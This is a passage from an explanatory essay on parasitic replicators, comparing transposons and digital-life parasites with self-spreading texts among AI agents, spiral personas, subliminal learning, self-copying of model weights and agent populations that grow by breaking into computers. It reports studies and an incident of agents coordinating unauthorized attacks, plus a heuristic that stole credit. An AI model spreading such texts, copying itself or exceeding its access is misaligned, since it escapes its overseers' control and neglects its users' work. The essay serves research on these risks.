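Parasites can also persist without causing a collapse. Berezovskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Co-evolution of replicators and their parasites*, found that hosts and parasites can coexist stably even in a well-mixed population if the parasite's copying depends only on the availability of hosts, not on other resources in the environment. Colizzi and Hogeweg (2016), in *Parasites Sustain and Enhance RNA-Like Replicators through Spatial Self-Organisation*, modeled replicators that interact only with their neighbors. Strong parasites indirectly favored hosts that copied better, and when copying took longer, the parasites evolved to be weaker.

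Koonin and colleagues point out that parasites invariably appear in simulations of replicators, but modelers sometimes build the parasites in, which weakens this evidence. For example, the main model in *On the Origin of DNA Genomes* defined parasites as a separate class that couldn't copy others but was easier to copy. When the researchers removed this class, replicators still differed in how much they helped to copy others, but there was no sharp boundary between helpers and parasites.

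### Parasites in computer memory

Parasites arose unplanned in Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray described in 1991. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) explains that Ray wrote one self-copying program and let its descendants mutate and compete for memory and processor time.

Ray's original program had 80 instructions. Its descendants soon included 45-instruction programs that lacked the code for copying. They copied themselves by finding this code in a neighboring program and running it. A single mutation could produce such a parasite by causing a program to miscalculate its length and copy only its first 45 instructions.

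In Tierra, self-replicating programs could read and run one another's code but not overwrite it, so parasites could use a neighbor's code to copy themselves without damaging it directly. But the parasites took less time to copy than their neighbors and competed with them for space. When parasites became too common, they ran short of neighbors with the code they needed.

Some longer programs then evolved to exploit the parasites. When a parasite ran their copying code, the code made the parasite's processor copy the longer program instead. After the parasites disappeared, programs evolved that could copy themselves only with help from similar neighbors. Cheaters of just 27 instructions then exploited this cooperation, another strategy Ray had not planned.

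Avida, a later system, also contains self-copying programs that compete for memory and processor time. In 2014, Luis Zaman and colleagues used it to study how parasites affect their hosts. They added the parasites deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how parasites arise. Each parasite ran inside a host program and took some of its processor time. It could enter only if it performed at least one of the same logical tasks as the host. Hosts that evolved alongside parasites came to perform more complex tasks than hosts that evolved without them.

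Other experiments tested whether the replicators themselves can arise without a designer. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) generated a billion random Avida programs at each of three lengths. Of these three billion programs, 170 could copy themselves and have offspring that did the same.

| Length of program | Replicators per billion random programs |
|---|---|
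| 8 instructions | 6 |
| 15 instructions | 58 |
| 30 instructions | 106 |

Any particular program of 15 instructions has only about a 6 in 10²² chance of appearing at random, so a rate of 58 self-copying programs per billion random ones means that a great many different programs can copy themselves. About 97% of the 170 replicators could at least double their fitness in 1,000 generations of evolution.

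Many self-replicating programs found among random computer programs didn't copy themselves exactly. In *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators*, LaBar, Hintze and Adami (2016) repeated an earlier analysis of random programs with the length of offspring fixed at 15 instructions. Of a billion random programs, 75 could replicate, but only 22 made perfect copies when mutation was turned off. The others produced offspring that differed from them but could still reproduce, and these lines eventually produced exact copiers.

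Avida makes replication easier by providing separate instructions for reserving memory, copying an instruction and splitting off the offspring. A random program only has to combine them correctly. Replication in these experiments was unplanned in one sense, but the designers had supplied the instructions it needed.

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used simpler programming languages and didn't reward copying. In one version, they started with 131,072 random programs of 64 bytes each. The computer repeatedly joined two programs, ran them as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then separated them. Self-replicators tended to arise, even without random mutations, because the programs kept changing one another.

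When one of these replicators copies itself over its partner, it erases the partner's program. But it contains its own copying instructions, so it isn't the same kind of parasite as Tierra's 45-instruction programs. The experiment is better evidence that copying can start unplanned than that parasites then arise.

### Rules that claim credit

In some learning systems, parts compete for credit instead of copying themselves directly. Eurisko, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat described in 1983, used rules of thumb called heuristics to make discoveries in mathematics, circuit design and other fields. It also created new heuristics and rated how useful they seemed.

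One new rule, H59, soon reached nearly the highest possible rating, 999. Lenat couldn't at first see why, but then found that whenever Eurisko made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. It received credit for the work of other rules, though nobody had designed it to do so.

Lenat had trouble preventing this kind of cheating because the rules could change any of Eurisko's code, including any safeguards he added. He eventually put a small part of the code where the rules couldn't modify it.

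Eurisko's rule H59 resembles a selfish element in one important way, since it gained from the system's method of selection without doing the work the method was meant to reward. But Lenat reports only that the rule was rated highly, not that it multiplied. Eurisko did create variations on rules that seemed successful, so credit could in principle have led to more copies. Without evidence that this happened, H59 is an example of false credit, but not clearly a parasitic replicator.

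Credit and copying are more closely linked in the computer scientist John Holland's classifier systems. These consist of many simple if-then rules, each with a numerical rating called its strength. To act, a rule must give up part of its strength to the rules that set up the conditions for it. Rules that act when the system succeeds receive a reward. The system then copies strong rules, with some changes, and discards weak ones.

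A made-up example shows how a useless rule can benefit. Suppose that each rule loses a tenth of its strength whenever it acts, and that every success brings a reward of 100. A useful rule that acts alone settles at a strength of 1,000, where its loss equals its reward. If a useless rule starts to act at the same moments and takes half of the reward, it gains strength only at the useful rule's expense. Both settle at 500, so the system is equally likely to copy either one.

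Robert Smith found parasitic rules in a classifier system in 1994, when he tested it on a task that depended entirely on its own memory. The system developed fairly effective signals for storing information, but parasitic rules limited its performance. He suggested that such rules might be inevitable when a system has to evolve its own signals. He proposed combining rules into larger structures, in which parasites would be easier to distinguish from useful rules.

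### Conditions that favor parasites

A parasite can leave out the copying machinery only if it can use machinery from another source. Qβ replicase copies any RNA with the right signals, and Tierra let each program run its neighbors' code. Without that access, the 45-instruction programs couldn't have reproduced. The machinery also has to accept a copy with parts missing, which is a condition of Koonin and colleagues' argument. The easier it is to remove the useful parts without preventing copying, the more often parasites will arise.

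Parasites can be copied without doing useful work because the process that decides what to copy usually relies on an indirect sign of usefulness. Replicase responds to a signal in one part of an RNA, whether or not that RNA encodes working replicase. Eurisko credited heuristics using a list of names, and a classifier system can reward a rule for acting at the right time even if the rule contributed nothing. Checking each contribution directly would prevent some of this cheating, but it could take more resources than the cheating does.

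Like outcrossing in sexual species, mixing between droplets, cells or programs lets a parasite reach new hosts before it ruins its current one. The amount of mixing matters as much as whether it occurs. In Matsumura's experiment, the molecules mixed after every round, but they spent enough time apart for selection between droplets to limit the parasites.

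## What copies itself in AI systems without anyone intending it?

Tierra's designer built it to copy programs, and parasitic programs then evolved in it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, instead learn from huge amounts of text how to continue a text. But one model's output can become another model's input, or part of the data that developers use to train the next model. Anyone with access to a model's file can also copy it. A replicator could spread by any of these routes.

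Computers copy things all the time, and very few of those things behave like a transposon. Four questions help to pick out the ones that might:

1. Does something copy it?
2. Do the copies keep its variations?
3. Do those variations change how many copies arise?
4. Does a host bear a cost?

A transposon passes all four tests. A file that a computer backs up every night passes the first two, because the backup reproduces any errors in the file. But an error doesn't lead to more backups, so the file can't evolve to get copied more often. A joke that people enjoy repeating may pass the first three tests, but it isn't a parasite if it harms nobody.

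The third test is the hardest to apply because it requires comparing variants. Showing that something is common isn't enough, since many similar texts could all be copies of one original, or many models could have produced them independently.

### Text that passes between agents

An agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to edit files or run programs. It works from a limited amount of text, its context, which usually begins with standing instructions called the system prompt. When the context is wiped, the agent keeps only what it has saved in files. Many agents therefore save notes, and in some setups one of these files is added to the system prompt each time the agent starts.

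A piece of text can spread without anyone intending it if an agent reads it in a message, saves it and later repeats it to other agents. People have also deliberately written prompts that spread themselves through networks of agents.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) measured how well ideas and instructions spread between agents. It used texts written for the purpose, so the results show how far such a text can spread but not how often one would arise on its own.

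In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project. One of them had a text promoting an idea in its system prompt and could only send messages. At the end, the researchers checked whether the other agents' memory files promoted the idea. Harmless ideas, such as a passion for protecting whales, generally spread better than harmful ones. A text calling for AI to dominate humans spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

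Agents that took up an idea often dropped their assigned work, so the burden on the host was easy to see. One group began writing software to translate whale calls. The researchers rarely saw seriously harmful actions.

The idea spread much less when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to pass it on. Much of the success in the first arrangement came from one persistent sender, but a replicator's new copies must also spread.

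### Which copies last

The researchers tested this with chains of up to ten steps. At each step, an agent carrying the text met a new agent, and the context was wiped afterward. Only the files remained, so they corresponded to the germline. An idea that stayed in the context was not passed on, just as a transposon's jump in a liver cell is not inherited.

Agents passed a text on more often when they had saved it in the file that becomes part of the system prompt. In tests with texts that asked agents to perform a particular action, 88% of the agents that took up the text saved it there, and they passed it on in 55% of their meetings. The other 12% saved it elsewhere and passed it on in only 17% of theirs, mostly because they never brought it up.

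Together, these figures give a chance of about one half per meeting. If a carrier meets *m* agents that could take up the text, and each does so with probability *p*, then

R = *pm*

If *p* is one half, the text spreads when each carrier meets more than two such agents on average before losing it. The researchers set the number of meetings themselves, so the experiment measured *p* but not R.

Agents often put an idea in their own words when they passed it on, and its content changed. A text promoting American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on Linux computers. Another, promoting rights for AI, lost its position on rights and kept only the custom of recognizing the next agent. Both texts kept spreading. Spiegelman's RNA similarly lost the parts it didn't need for copying.

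Texts that agents copied word for word kept their content much better. Some still changed, and the researchers report some evidence that selection acted on these texts in longer runs. The texts therefore come close to passing all four tests, though only after people made them and placed them in a favorable environment.

That environment included agents with little else to do. Agents with tasks spread the texts less, mainly because the tasks distracted them. A short warning in the system prompt stopped the spread almost completely. Newer or more capable models weren't always safer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't pass on the texts at all, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

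### Agents on a social network

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of spread outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a social network that had tens of thousands of AI agents at its peak. They found several attempts to start it, but no evidence that any had been very successful. They also failed to make a text spread through messages alone on their own imitation of the site. Agents trusted posts less than direct messages, and other posts diluted the text.

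*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined Moltbook's first three and a half days and found a great many duplicate posts. Agents repeatedly copying a few templates could explain them, but so could people or simple bots posting the same text repeatedly. The study couldn't confirm that agents had written everything independently. The duplicates show that something copied the posts, but not whether anything in the posts caused the copying.

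### Claims that need several supporters

Agents can also adopt a claim that contains no instruction to repeat it. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured how an agent's probability of adopting a claim changed with the number of other agents endorsing it. The probability stayed low until the number of endorsements approached a threshold, then rose steeply. The threshold depended on the claim's plausibility, its source's reliability and the agent's disposition.

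A made-up example shows how this affects R. Suppose agents adopt a claim 2% of the time after one endorsement and 70% of the time after three. A lone supporter in contact with ten others persuades 0.2 of them on average, so the claim dies out. Three supporters who share the same ten contacts persuade seven on average. The claim has to be locally common before it can spread, much like a spore killer.

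This fits the finding that claims spread further in networks where an agent's contacts are also connected to one another. It could help explain why an established consensus was much harder to remove than to create, since each supporter was surrounded by other supporters.

Preferences can pass between agents too. *Contagion Networks* (2026) studied agents that judge answers and have different biases, such as a preference for answers that cite evidence. When all the agents used models from the same family, between 14% and 30% of a preference passed from one agent to another. At 30% per step, less than 3% of the original preference would remain after three steps.

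The study also reports that a preference could grow in a loop of three agents running on different models, even though only 12% to 19% passed between any two of them. Influence that weak can't produce growth by itself, because each agent would receive at most 19% from each of the other two, or 38% in total. The growth must also depend on something else, perhaps how much of its own preference each agent keeps. The figures for agents from one family are also rough, because they come from only two runs.

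### Spiral personas

The best-known candidate outside the laboratory is a group of similar personas that spread with the help of people. A persona is a stable character that a language model takes on in conversation. Adele Lopez described the group in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* in September 2025, and called them spiral personas because they often talked about spirals, recursion and their own awakening.

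She found them by looking through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit. On many of them, a user announced that an AI had "awakened" and then began posting long texts that the persona had written. Over time, posts about the persona replaced posts about the user's earlier interests, until the AI seemed to be writing almost everything.

Some of these posts contained what the users called seeds, short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Others contained spores, which record a specific persona so that it can continue in a new conversation or on another model. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the intended kind of persona. Some users also posted manifestos that they said were meant to get these ideas into future models' training data.

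Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April. Nearly all seemed to have begun with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had updated it on March 27, which fits the timing better than the late-April update many people blamed. ChatGPT's ability to remember earlier conversations may also have contributed, but OpenAI announced it only on April 10, after the rise had begun.

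Lopez considered the effects on users harmless in many cases and helpful in a few, but thought most cases were parasitic, mainly because the personas reinforced false beliefs. A search of public posts can't establish how common any of this was, because it would miss people who talked to such a persona privately or soon lost interest.

### What would the replicator be?

Lopez treated the persona as the active party and the language model as the material it runs on. According to a 2026 essay that applied ideas from the study of parasites, the replicator is instead the pattern of text that can persist in both people and models, and the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be friendly and sincere while the text that produces it spreads at the user's expense.

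This view fits the definition of a replicator better. A user can copy a seed word for word, and changing its wording can affect how many people share it and how often it works, so seeds pass the first test and probably the second. Lopez reports that users and their personas designed and tested seeds for this purpose, so they plausibly pass the third as well. But nobody seems to have compared how far different versions of a seed spread.

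The users also shared the seeds on purpose. The unintended part is that OpenAI released a chatbot whose output led people to do so.

Personas can also resemble one another without being copied between users. If GPT-4o tended to talk about spirals in certain conversations, thousands of people could have met the same persona independently. Papadopoulos and colleagues found evidence of such a tendency. They had a language model write new texts meant to spread, and compared these with texts selected over many rounds for how well they spread.

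| Theme | Share of new texts | Share of selected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness or persistence | 96% | 99% |
| Resonance, echoes or mirrors | 29% | 22% |
| A coming unity of all minds or systems | 50% | 14% |

Selection had hardly made the first theme more common and had made the other two rarer, so most of the style came from the model that wrote the texts. Some of the style may still have helped the texts spread, since they spread less well on average with the themes removed, especially when the texts were harmful.

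Biologists concluded that the P element had moved between fly species because the copies were almost identical in sequence. Similar evidence that a persona had moved between models would be shared wording or arbitrary details that two models would be unlikely to produce independently. Shared themes are much weaker evidence.

### Predictions for 2026

The 2026 essay made several testable predictions. If selection was shaping these texts, distinct strains should appear within about a year, each suited to one way of spreading. Useful behavior, such as sharing seeds, should persist, while decorative features, such as spirals, should change. If companies tried to suppress the personas, harder-to-detect versions should appear within months. There should also be more very mild and very harmful cases, with fewer in between.

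It said that finding the personas much the same in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection. Finding personas that each used several ways of spreading would also count against the comparison with parasites.

Little evidence suggests that the main prediction came true. No survey seems to have followed the personas closely enough to identify separate strains. Lopez's original cases also fit the comparison poorly in one respect, because a single user and persona often combined seeds, spores, websites and manifestos.

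The phenomenon may instead have shrunk. A moderator of a Reddit forum about controlling AI had the impression that such posts had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number, but hadn't counted them. Someone who had been following individual cases rechecked them in December 2025 and found only about half still active.

Neither report is strong evidence. The number of active cases in a fixed group tends to fall over time because nobody adds new ones. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT only in February 2026, after the December check, so the removal can't explain the decline, although some people have credited it. But fewer people were already using GPT-4o by December because it had stopped being the default model in August 2025.

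A decline after GPT-4o's retirement would still say something about R. Suppose that GPT-4o produced some cases by itself and that each case led to R others through seeds. If R is below 1, each spontaneous case leads to a total of

1/(1 − R)

cases, including itself. With an R of 0.5, half of all cases would come from copying, but the whole phenomenon would fade once the spontaneous cases stopped. Copying can therefore play a large part in an outbreak that can't sustain itself.

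### Text that returns as training data

Posts by agents can affect future models even if no other agent repeats them, because developers train models on text from the web. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) tested this by further training models on Moltbook posts. The models' alignment scores, which measure how well their behavior matched what their developers wanted, fell to between 70% and 80%. The models also gave fewer correct answers on a test of common misconceptions.

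This shows that the posts can harm a model trained on them. For a post to replicate, the new model would also have to produce similar posts, and these would have to get into later training data. A feature that made this more likely could then become more common with each new model. The experiment covers only one step of that loop.

Training on another model's output can also pass on a trait that the output never mentions. Cloud and colleagues, who reported this in 2025, called it subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They then removed any output that wasn't purely numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student named cats more often than it had before training. The researchers didn't find the effect when teacher and student came from different base models.

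In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. LoRA is a training method that uses relatively little compute. It leaves a model's original weights (the numbers that determine its output) unchanged and learns a small addition to them. The size of this addition, called its rank, affected how much of the trait passed on. When the researchers trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

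The effect also depended on the system prompt. One open model normally mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After LoRA training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, this rose to 50.4% at the best rank when training and testing used the same system prompt. When the same student was tested without a system prompt, the share was only 12.9%. With a different prompt, used in both training and testing, it reached 97.9%.

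Subliminal learning can therefore be strong, but a small change in the setup can remove it. Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover every case. Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI's models, which they trained through a service whose training method isn't public.

A hidden trait can pass the first two tests under these conditions, but it seems to fail the third. A fondness for wolves doesn't make anyone more likely to choose a model as a teacher. A trait that did, such as a tendency to flatter the people choosing, could become more common by being passed on this way.

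### Copies of whole models

An agent with access to a model's weights could copy the file and start the model on another computer. RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025, divided this into separate tasks. Models then could do many of the tasks but struggled with others, such as keeping the copies running reliably. Newer models are much more capable, so those results give little idea of what is possible now.

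Even if an agent managed to copy itself, the copying wouldn't necessarily lead to evolution. Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that copying a file normally reproduces it exactly, so selection has no new variation to act on. People can introduce variation by retraining a copy, and they may then download the more popular versions more often. Hintze thinks models that copy and retrain themselves might adapt, but he didn't test this.

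Hintze tested several ways of copying that can introduce errors, using very small language models. In the simplest, a model writes out a short program, which then trains a new model to write out the same program. The program serves as the genome. An AI model wrote the first program at Hintze's request, so this replication was deliberate.

Each model in the line produced 20 offspring, of which 14 or 15 had an exact copy of the program. The others had errors, all of them fatal. Hintze then added text that the program never used. An error in this text did no harm, and all 20 offspring of the model that carried the error inherited it, so the small models passed the second test.

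One experiment tested whether selection could improve copying, starting with a model that copied itself badly. A hundred such models each received a fixed amount of computing, which they used up by training and producing offspring. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. Two mutations that spread through the whole population caused the increase.

An earlier version of the experiment chose parents by how quickly they replicated. One mutant was very fast because it barely trained its model, but its offspring couldn't replicate. It took 99 of the 100 parent places in one generation, and the population died out in the next. Selection favored the mutant for its speed, which was only an indirect sign of successful copying.

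Text that didn't affect selection gradually decayed. One line of models carried a short story in its genome, and after 300 steps the story had shrunk from 2,141 characters to 1,282. The shorter version also took fewer resources to copy.

### Evolution that switches itself off

Hintze also tried using the weights as the genome. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights and made small random changes. He ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates and selected them for success at a simple game. The first model made the right move about half the time.

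The populations improved to only 57–60% on average. At the highest mutation rate, most died out because harmful changes accumulated. Twelve others survived by disabling the part of the program that caused mutations. Their offspring no longer had fatal errors, so they did better than their rivals, but they could no longer adapt.

To prevent this, Hintze then gave exact copies no chance to reproduce, and all 80 populations he tested that way died out. These results cover only a few designs, and another might protect the copying program while letting other parts vary. But they suggest that selection for reliable copying can end a replicator's evolution.

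Large models could in principle reproduce by training new models on their output. Hintze tried this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small commercial model with 600 million weights. He trained a new model on about two billion tokens, which are pieces of text roughly the length of a short word. This took about two days on a rented data-center chip or three on a powerful home graphics card.

The new model learned to reproduce the copying program almost perfectly, but on a set of standard tests it kept only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Better copies would need more training, and Hintze estimates that training a population of 100 models on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on one home graphics card.

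### When could a population of agents grow?

A group of agents could grow without exact copying if its members started new agents or recruited existing ones. In *Ecology of AI Agents*, Crawley and Tanaka (2026) model misaligned agents that do this by breaking into other computers. Their concern follows an incident in which OpenAI's agents used a shared message board to coordinate unauthorized attacks on outside systems. By their account, the agents shared security weaknesses they had found, which shows that useful information can spread among agents without anyone planning it. It doesn't show that anything in the messages caused agents to repeat them.

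In the model, *N* agents make a joint attempt to add more, which succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). A success adds an average of *κ* agents for each existing one, and a fraction *μ* of the agents is lost in the meantime. Over one round of this,

R = 1 + *κp*(*N*) − *μ*

The population grows if *p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*/*κ*.

Suppose that a group loses a fifth of its agents in each round and that each success by the group adds two agents for every existing one. The group then grows on average only if its chance of success exceeds 10%. Crawley and Tanaka assume that larger groups succeed more often, with diminishing returns. For example, the chance of failure might be 0.95/*N*^0.02 for a group of *N* agents. The threshold for growth would then be about 15 agents. A group of ten would succeed about 9% of the time and shrink, while a group of 20 would succeed about 10.5% of the time and grow.

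A test of a few agents could therefore miss a danger that appears only in a larger group. But nobody has measured these quantities in a real population. The model also assumes that computers to break into don't run short and that larger groups aren't easier to detect. Because the mix of agents stays the same, the model describes growth rather than evolution.

### The candidates compared

The strongest evidence for all four tests comes from the texts in the first row below and the small models in the last row, which people deliberately made as replicators. No unplanned candidate has clearly passed the third test.

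| Candidate | Does something copy it? | Do copies keep its variations? | Do variations change how many copies arise? | Does a host bear a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts made to spread between agents | Yes, agents do | Mostly, if agents copy word for word | Yes, in experiments | Yes, agents neglect their tasks |
| Claims and preferences that agents adopt | Yes, agents do | Not established | More plausible claims spread more easily | Depends on the claim |
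| Seeds for spiral personas | Yes, users do | Probably | Plausible but not measured | Often, but it varies greatly |
| Agents' posts in training data | Not shown over a full cycle | Not established | Not established | Yes, lower scores in one study |
| Hidden traits in training data | Yes, between related models | Yes, under some conditions | No sign of it | Depends on the trait |
| Exact copies of a model's weights | Yes, people do and agents might | Yes, but copying adds no new ones | Possibly, if people retrain the copies | Yes, if they use someone's computer without permission |
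| Hintze's small models | Yes, they copy themselves with outside help | Yes | Yes | Only the computing he set aside for them |

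## How far does the comparison between genomes and AI systems hold?

People decide which AI models to train, copy and sell, but nobody decides which transposons a fly's cells will copy. Critics of evolutionary arguments about AI see this as the main difference. Some also doubt whether AI models inherit anything, and whether similar outputs are copies of one another.

### Who controls the copying?

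In 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection would favor selfish AI systems. AI systems meet the minimal conditions for natural selection because they differ from one another, people copy some more than others, and the copies keep many of the original's features.

Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that dogs meet the same conditions, yet people have bred many of them to be gentle and obedient. In their view, the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction and feral if it has escaped their control. Domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them to kill, as people have bred fighting dogs. But breeders usually have little reason to select for selfishness.

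In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, such as Tierra, in which selection arises from an open environment. They argue that such selection reliably produces cheating and parasitism. Both sides think an AI ecosystem of this kind would be dangerous, but they disagree about how close current AI is to becoming one.

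One disputed case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that improves coding agents. It picks an agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues consider this a step toward an ecosystem. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that people still determine which agents have offspring, because people chose the tests.

Some developers publish their models' weights, which lets anyone copy and modify them. Müller and colleagues argue that so many people then select models for so many purposes that the process looks more like ecology than breeding. Boudry replies that dog breeds and medieval crops also came from thousands of independent breeders. He adds that breeders with different preferences are less likely to converge on a single selfish type.

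Müller and colleagues also warn that online platforms may favor models that hold people's attention or get around filters. Boudry agrees that such models can do harm but says they would still reflect what somebody wanted.

### What a breeder can miss

This dispute is mostly about whole AI systems. A breeder who controls a host doesn't necessarily control the replicators inside it.

Breeders chose which Diversity Outbred mice to mate, yet the driver *R2d2* spread until they began testing the pups' DNA for it. Farmers have bred maize for thousands of years, and some maize lines still carry the driver Ab10.

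Boudry's point that selection by many breeders is still breeding applies best to traits that the breeders can see. It applies less well to a text in an agent's memory file or a post in a model's training data, because the person choosing the model may not know that the text exists.

Boudry and Friederich argue that calling genes selfish explains little when a person does the selecting. We can understand why a cocker spaniel has floppy ears without imagining its genes manipulating people. But nobody selected *R2d2*, and its effect on inheritance explains why it spread. The same reasoning would apply to a text that spread among agents without anyone choosing it.

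Some cases fall between breeding and an ecosystem. *The sterile society* argues that recommendation algorithms and language models can identify successful content without human intervention and keep updating their criteria in response to users' behavior. People designed these systems and provide the clicks, but perhaps nobody chose the kind of post that spreads.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

Boudry published a short version of his argument, *Domesticated, not feral*, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*) in July 2026. He accepted that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but thought Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was.

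*Reply to Boudry* (2026) answered that people will be able to judge complex AI systems only by their behavior, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs has about a 90% chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests.

Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responds that this was true of all breeding until recently, since people bred dogs for millennia without knowing any genetics. This is a fair reply to the claim that AI is no longer domesticated, but it doesn't address hidden replicators, because breeders who judge only by visible traits can easily overlook a meiotic driver.

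The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues warn that AI systems that deceive people could gain influence over them and eventually become able to replicate with heritable variation. Boudry objects that deception evolves only if it affects copying. A moth whose wing pattern fools birds is more likely to survive and reproduce, so genes for the pattern spread. A language model that misleads a user isn't copied more often as a result, and its developers will probably retrain it if they notice.

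Boudry is asking for the third test in the previous section, which is whether variations change the number of copies. Misleading users doesn't seem to get a model copied more often, but it could have that effect for a text. Chain letters that promise good luck to anyone who forwards them have spread for generations.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by breaking into other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but think it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. Boudry expects self-replicating AI to escape or be released at some point, and supports a ban on releasing it. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domesticated animals and plants that have returned to the wild, describes many precedents for such an escape.

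Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeding and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators to apply. They propose checking an AI system for five properties:

- It can start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code carry over to later instances.
- Something can vary them, for example by rewriting them or by further training.
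- Some versions do better than others because of rewards, popularity or an ability to evade controls.
- It can act on its surroundings, for example through a web browser, cloud computers or robots.

Rana and Singh propose asking whether a system can "become a lineage", not just how capable it is. This approach suits replicators inside a host because it covers prompts and memories as well as whole models. A system with all five properties could still be harmless, but would be a sensible place to look for unintended replication.

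### Do AI systems have heredity?

Developers often train a major new model from scratch, starting with random weights. It may be better because they improved the data or the training method, but it isn't the previous model's offspring. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes such systems as showing "persistence without descent". He compares the way retraining can preserve improvements to Lamarckian inheritance, the passing on of traits acquired during life.

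The objection is weaker for models made from other models. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, so the new version inherits its weights. Merging combines the weights of two or more models. Müller and colleagues treat the results as a kind of genetic material, and Rana and Singh agree.

A replicator can reproduce inside an AI system that has no parents. If agents pass a text from one memory file to another, the text has descendants even if all the agents run on the same unchanging model.

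Boudry and Friederich also argue that AI developers borrow so freely from one another that the lines of descent become tangled, which makes natural selection a poorer description of how models change. But moving between lines often helps a replicator that lives inside a host, as when the P element entered new fly species.

*A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that selection can act on things that don't reproduce. They can become more common relative to their rivals by lasting longer, for example. This may be a useful extension of the theory, but something that only lasts isn't a replicator in the sense used here, because nothing makes copies of it.

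### Copying or rebuilding?

When one text leads to a similar one, the similarity may not come from copying. The anthropologist Dan Sperber made this objection to the idea that culture consists of replicators. According to his cultural attraction theory, ideas often stay recognizable as they spread because people's minds rebuild them in similar ways.

Sperber argued that something counts as a copy only if the information that makes it similar to the original also came from the original. When someone hears a familiar song sung badly and then sings it correctly, the bad performance prompts the good one but isn't copied, because the correct notes come from memory.

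Researchers can distinguish copying from rebuilding by changing an arbitrary detail in the original, such as a name, and checking whether the change appears in later versions. If it does, the model probably copied it. If the usual form returns, the model probably rebuilt the text from its own tendencies. Researchers can also give the same model a similar task without showing it the original. If the output is much the same, copying isn't needed to explain the similarity.

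Researchers have also tested language models with a version of the telephone game, in which each model rewrites a text and passes it to the next. Acerbi and Stubbersfield reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, like people in similar experiments, was more likely to retain some kinds of content, including negative information and details that fit gender stereotypes.

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), Perez and colleagues tracked the toxicity, positivity, length and other properties of texts passed along chains of models. These properties tended to drift toward particular values, which partly depended on the model. The drift was stronger when the instructions gave the model more freedom, and stronger for toxicity than for length. Each text had only one successor, so no text could become more common by leaving more copies. The drift must therefore have come from how the models rewrote the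 texts.

### How faithful does copying have to be?

Most rewriting combines copying and rebuilding. To see how much copying evolution needs, take some measurable property of a text and let *a* be the value the model tends toward. Let *ρ* be the share of a text's difference from *a* that survives one rewriting. Perfect copying has *ρ* = 1 and complete rebuilding has *ρ* = 0. After *n* rewritings, *ρ*ⁿ of the original difference remains.

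Selection can counteract this drift. Suppose that in each round, the texts that agents pass on have an average value *S* higher than the average of all the texts. If the texts' average is already a distance *d* above *a*, the next round's average will be *ρ*(*d* + *S*) above it. The average stops changing at a distance of

*ρS*/(1 − *ρ*)

| Share of the difference that survives a rewriting (*ρ*) | Share left after five rewritings | Distance from *a* that selection can maintain |
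|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3% | *S* |
| 0.9 | 59% | 9*S* |
| 1 | 100% | No limit |

Many rounds of selection can move the texts at most a distance of *S* from the model's usual output when *ρ* is 0.5, and at most 9*S* when *ρ* is 0.9. Substantial evolution therefore needs fairly faithful copying.

An outbreak can happen without faithful copying. A forest fire spreads from tree to tree, and we could calculate its reproduction number, but a burning tree inherits nothing from the tree that set it alight. Likewise, a text that triggered similar behavior in every agent could spread widely without adapting. Faithful copying matters more to whether the text could evolve to get around a defense.

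AI systems show both copying and reconstruction. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, agents copied some texts word for word and reworded others. Spiral personas may combine the two processes, with users copying the seed and the model rebuilding most of the persona.

### Could part of a model be selfish?

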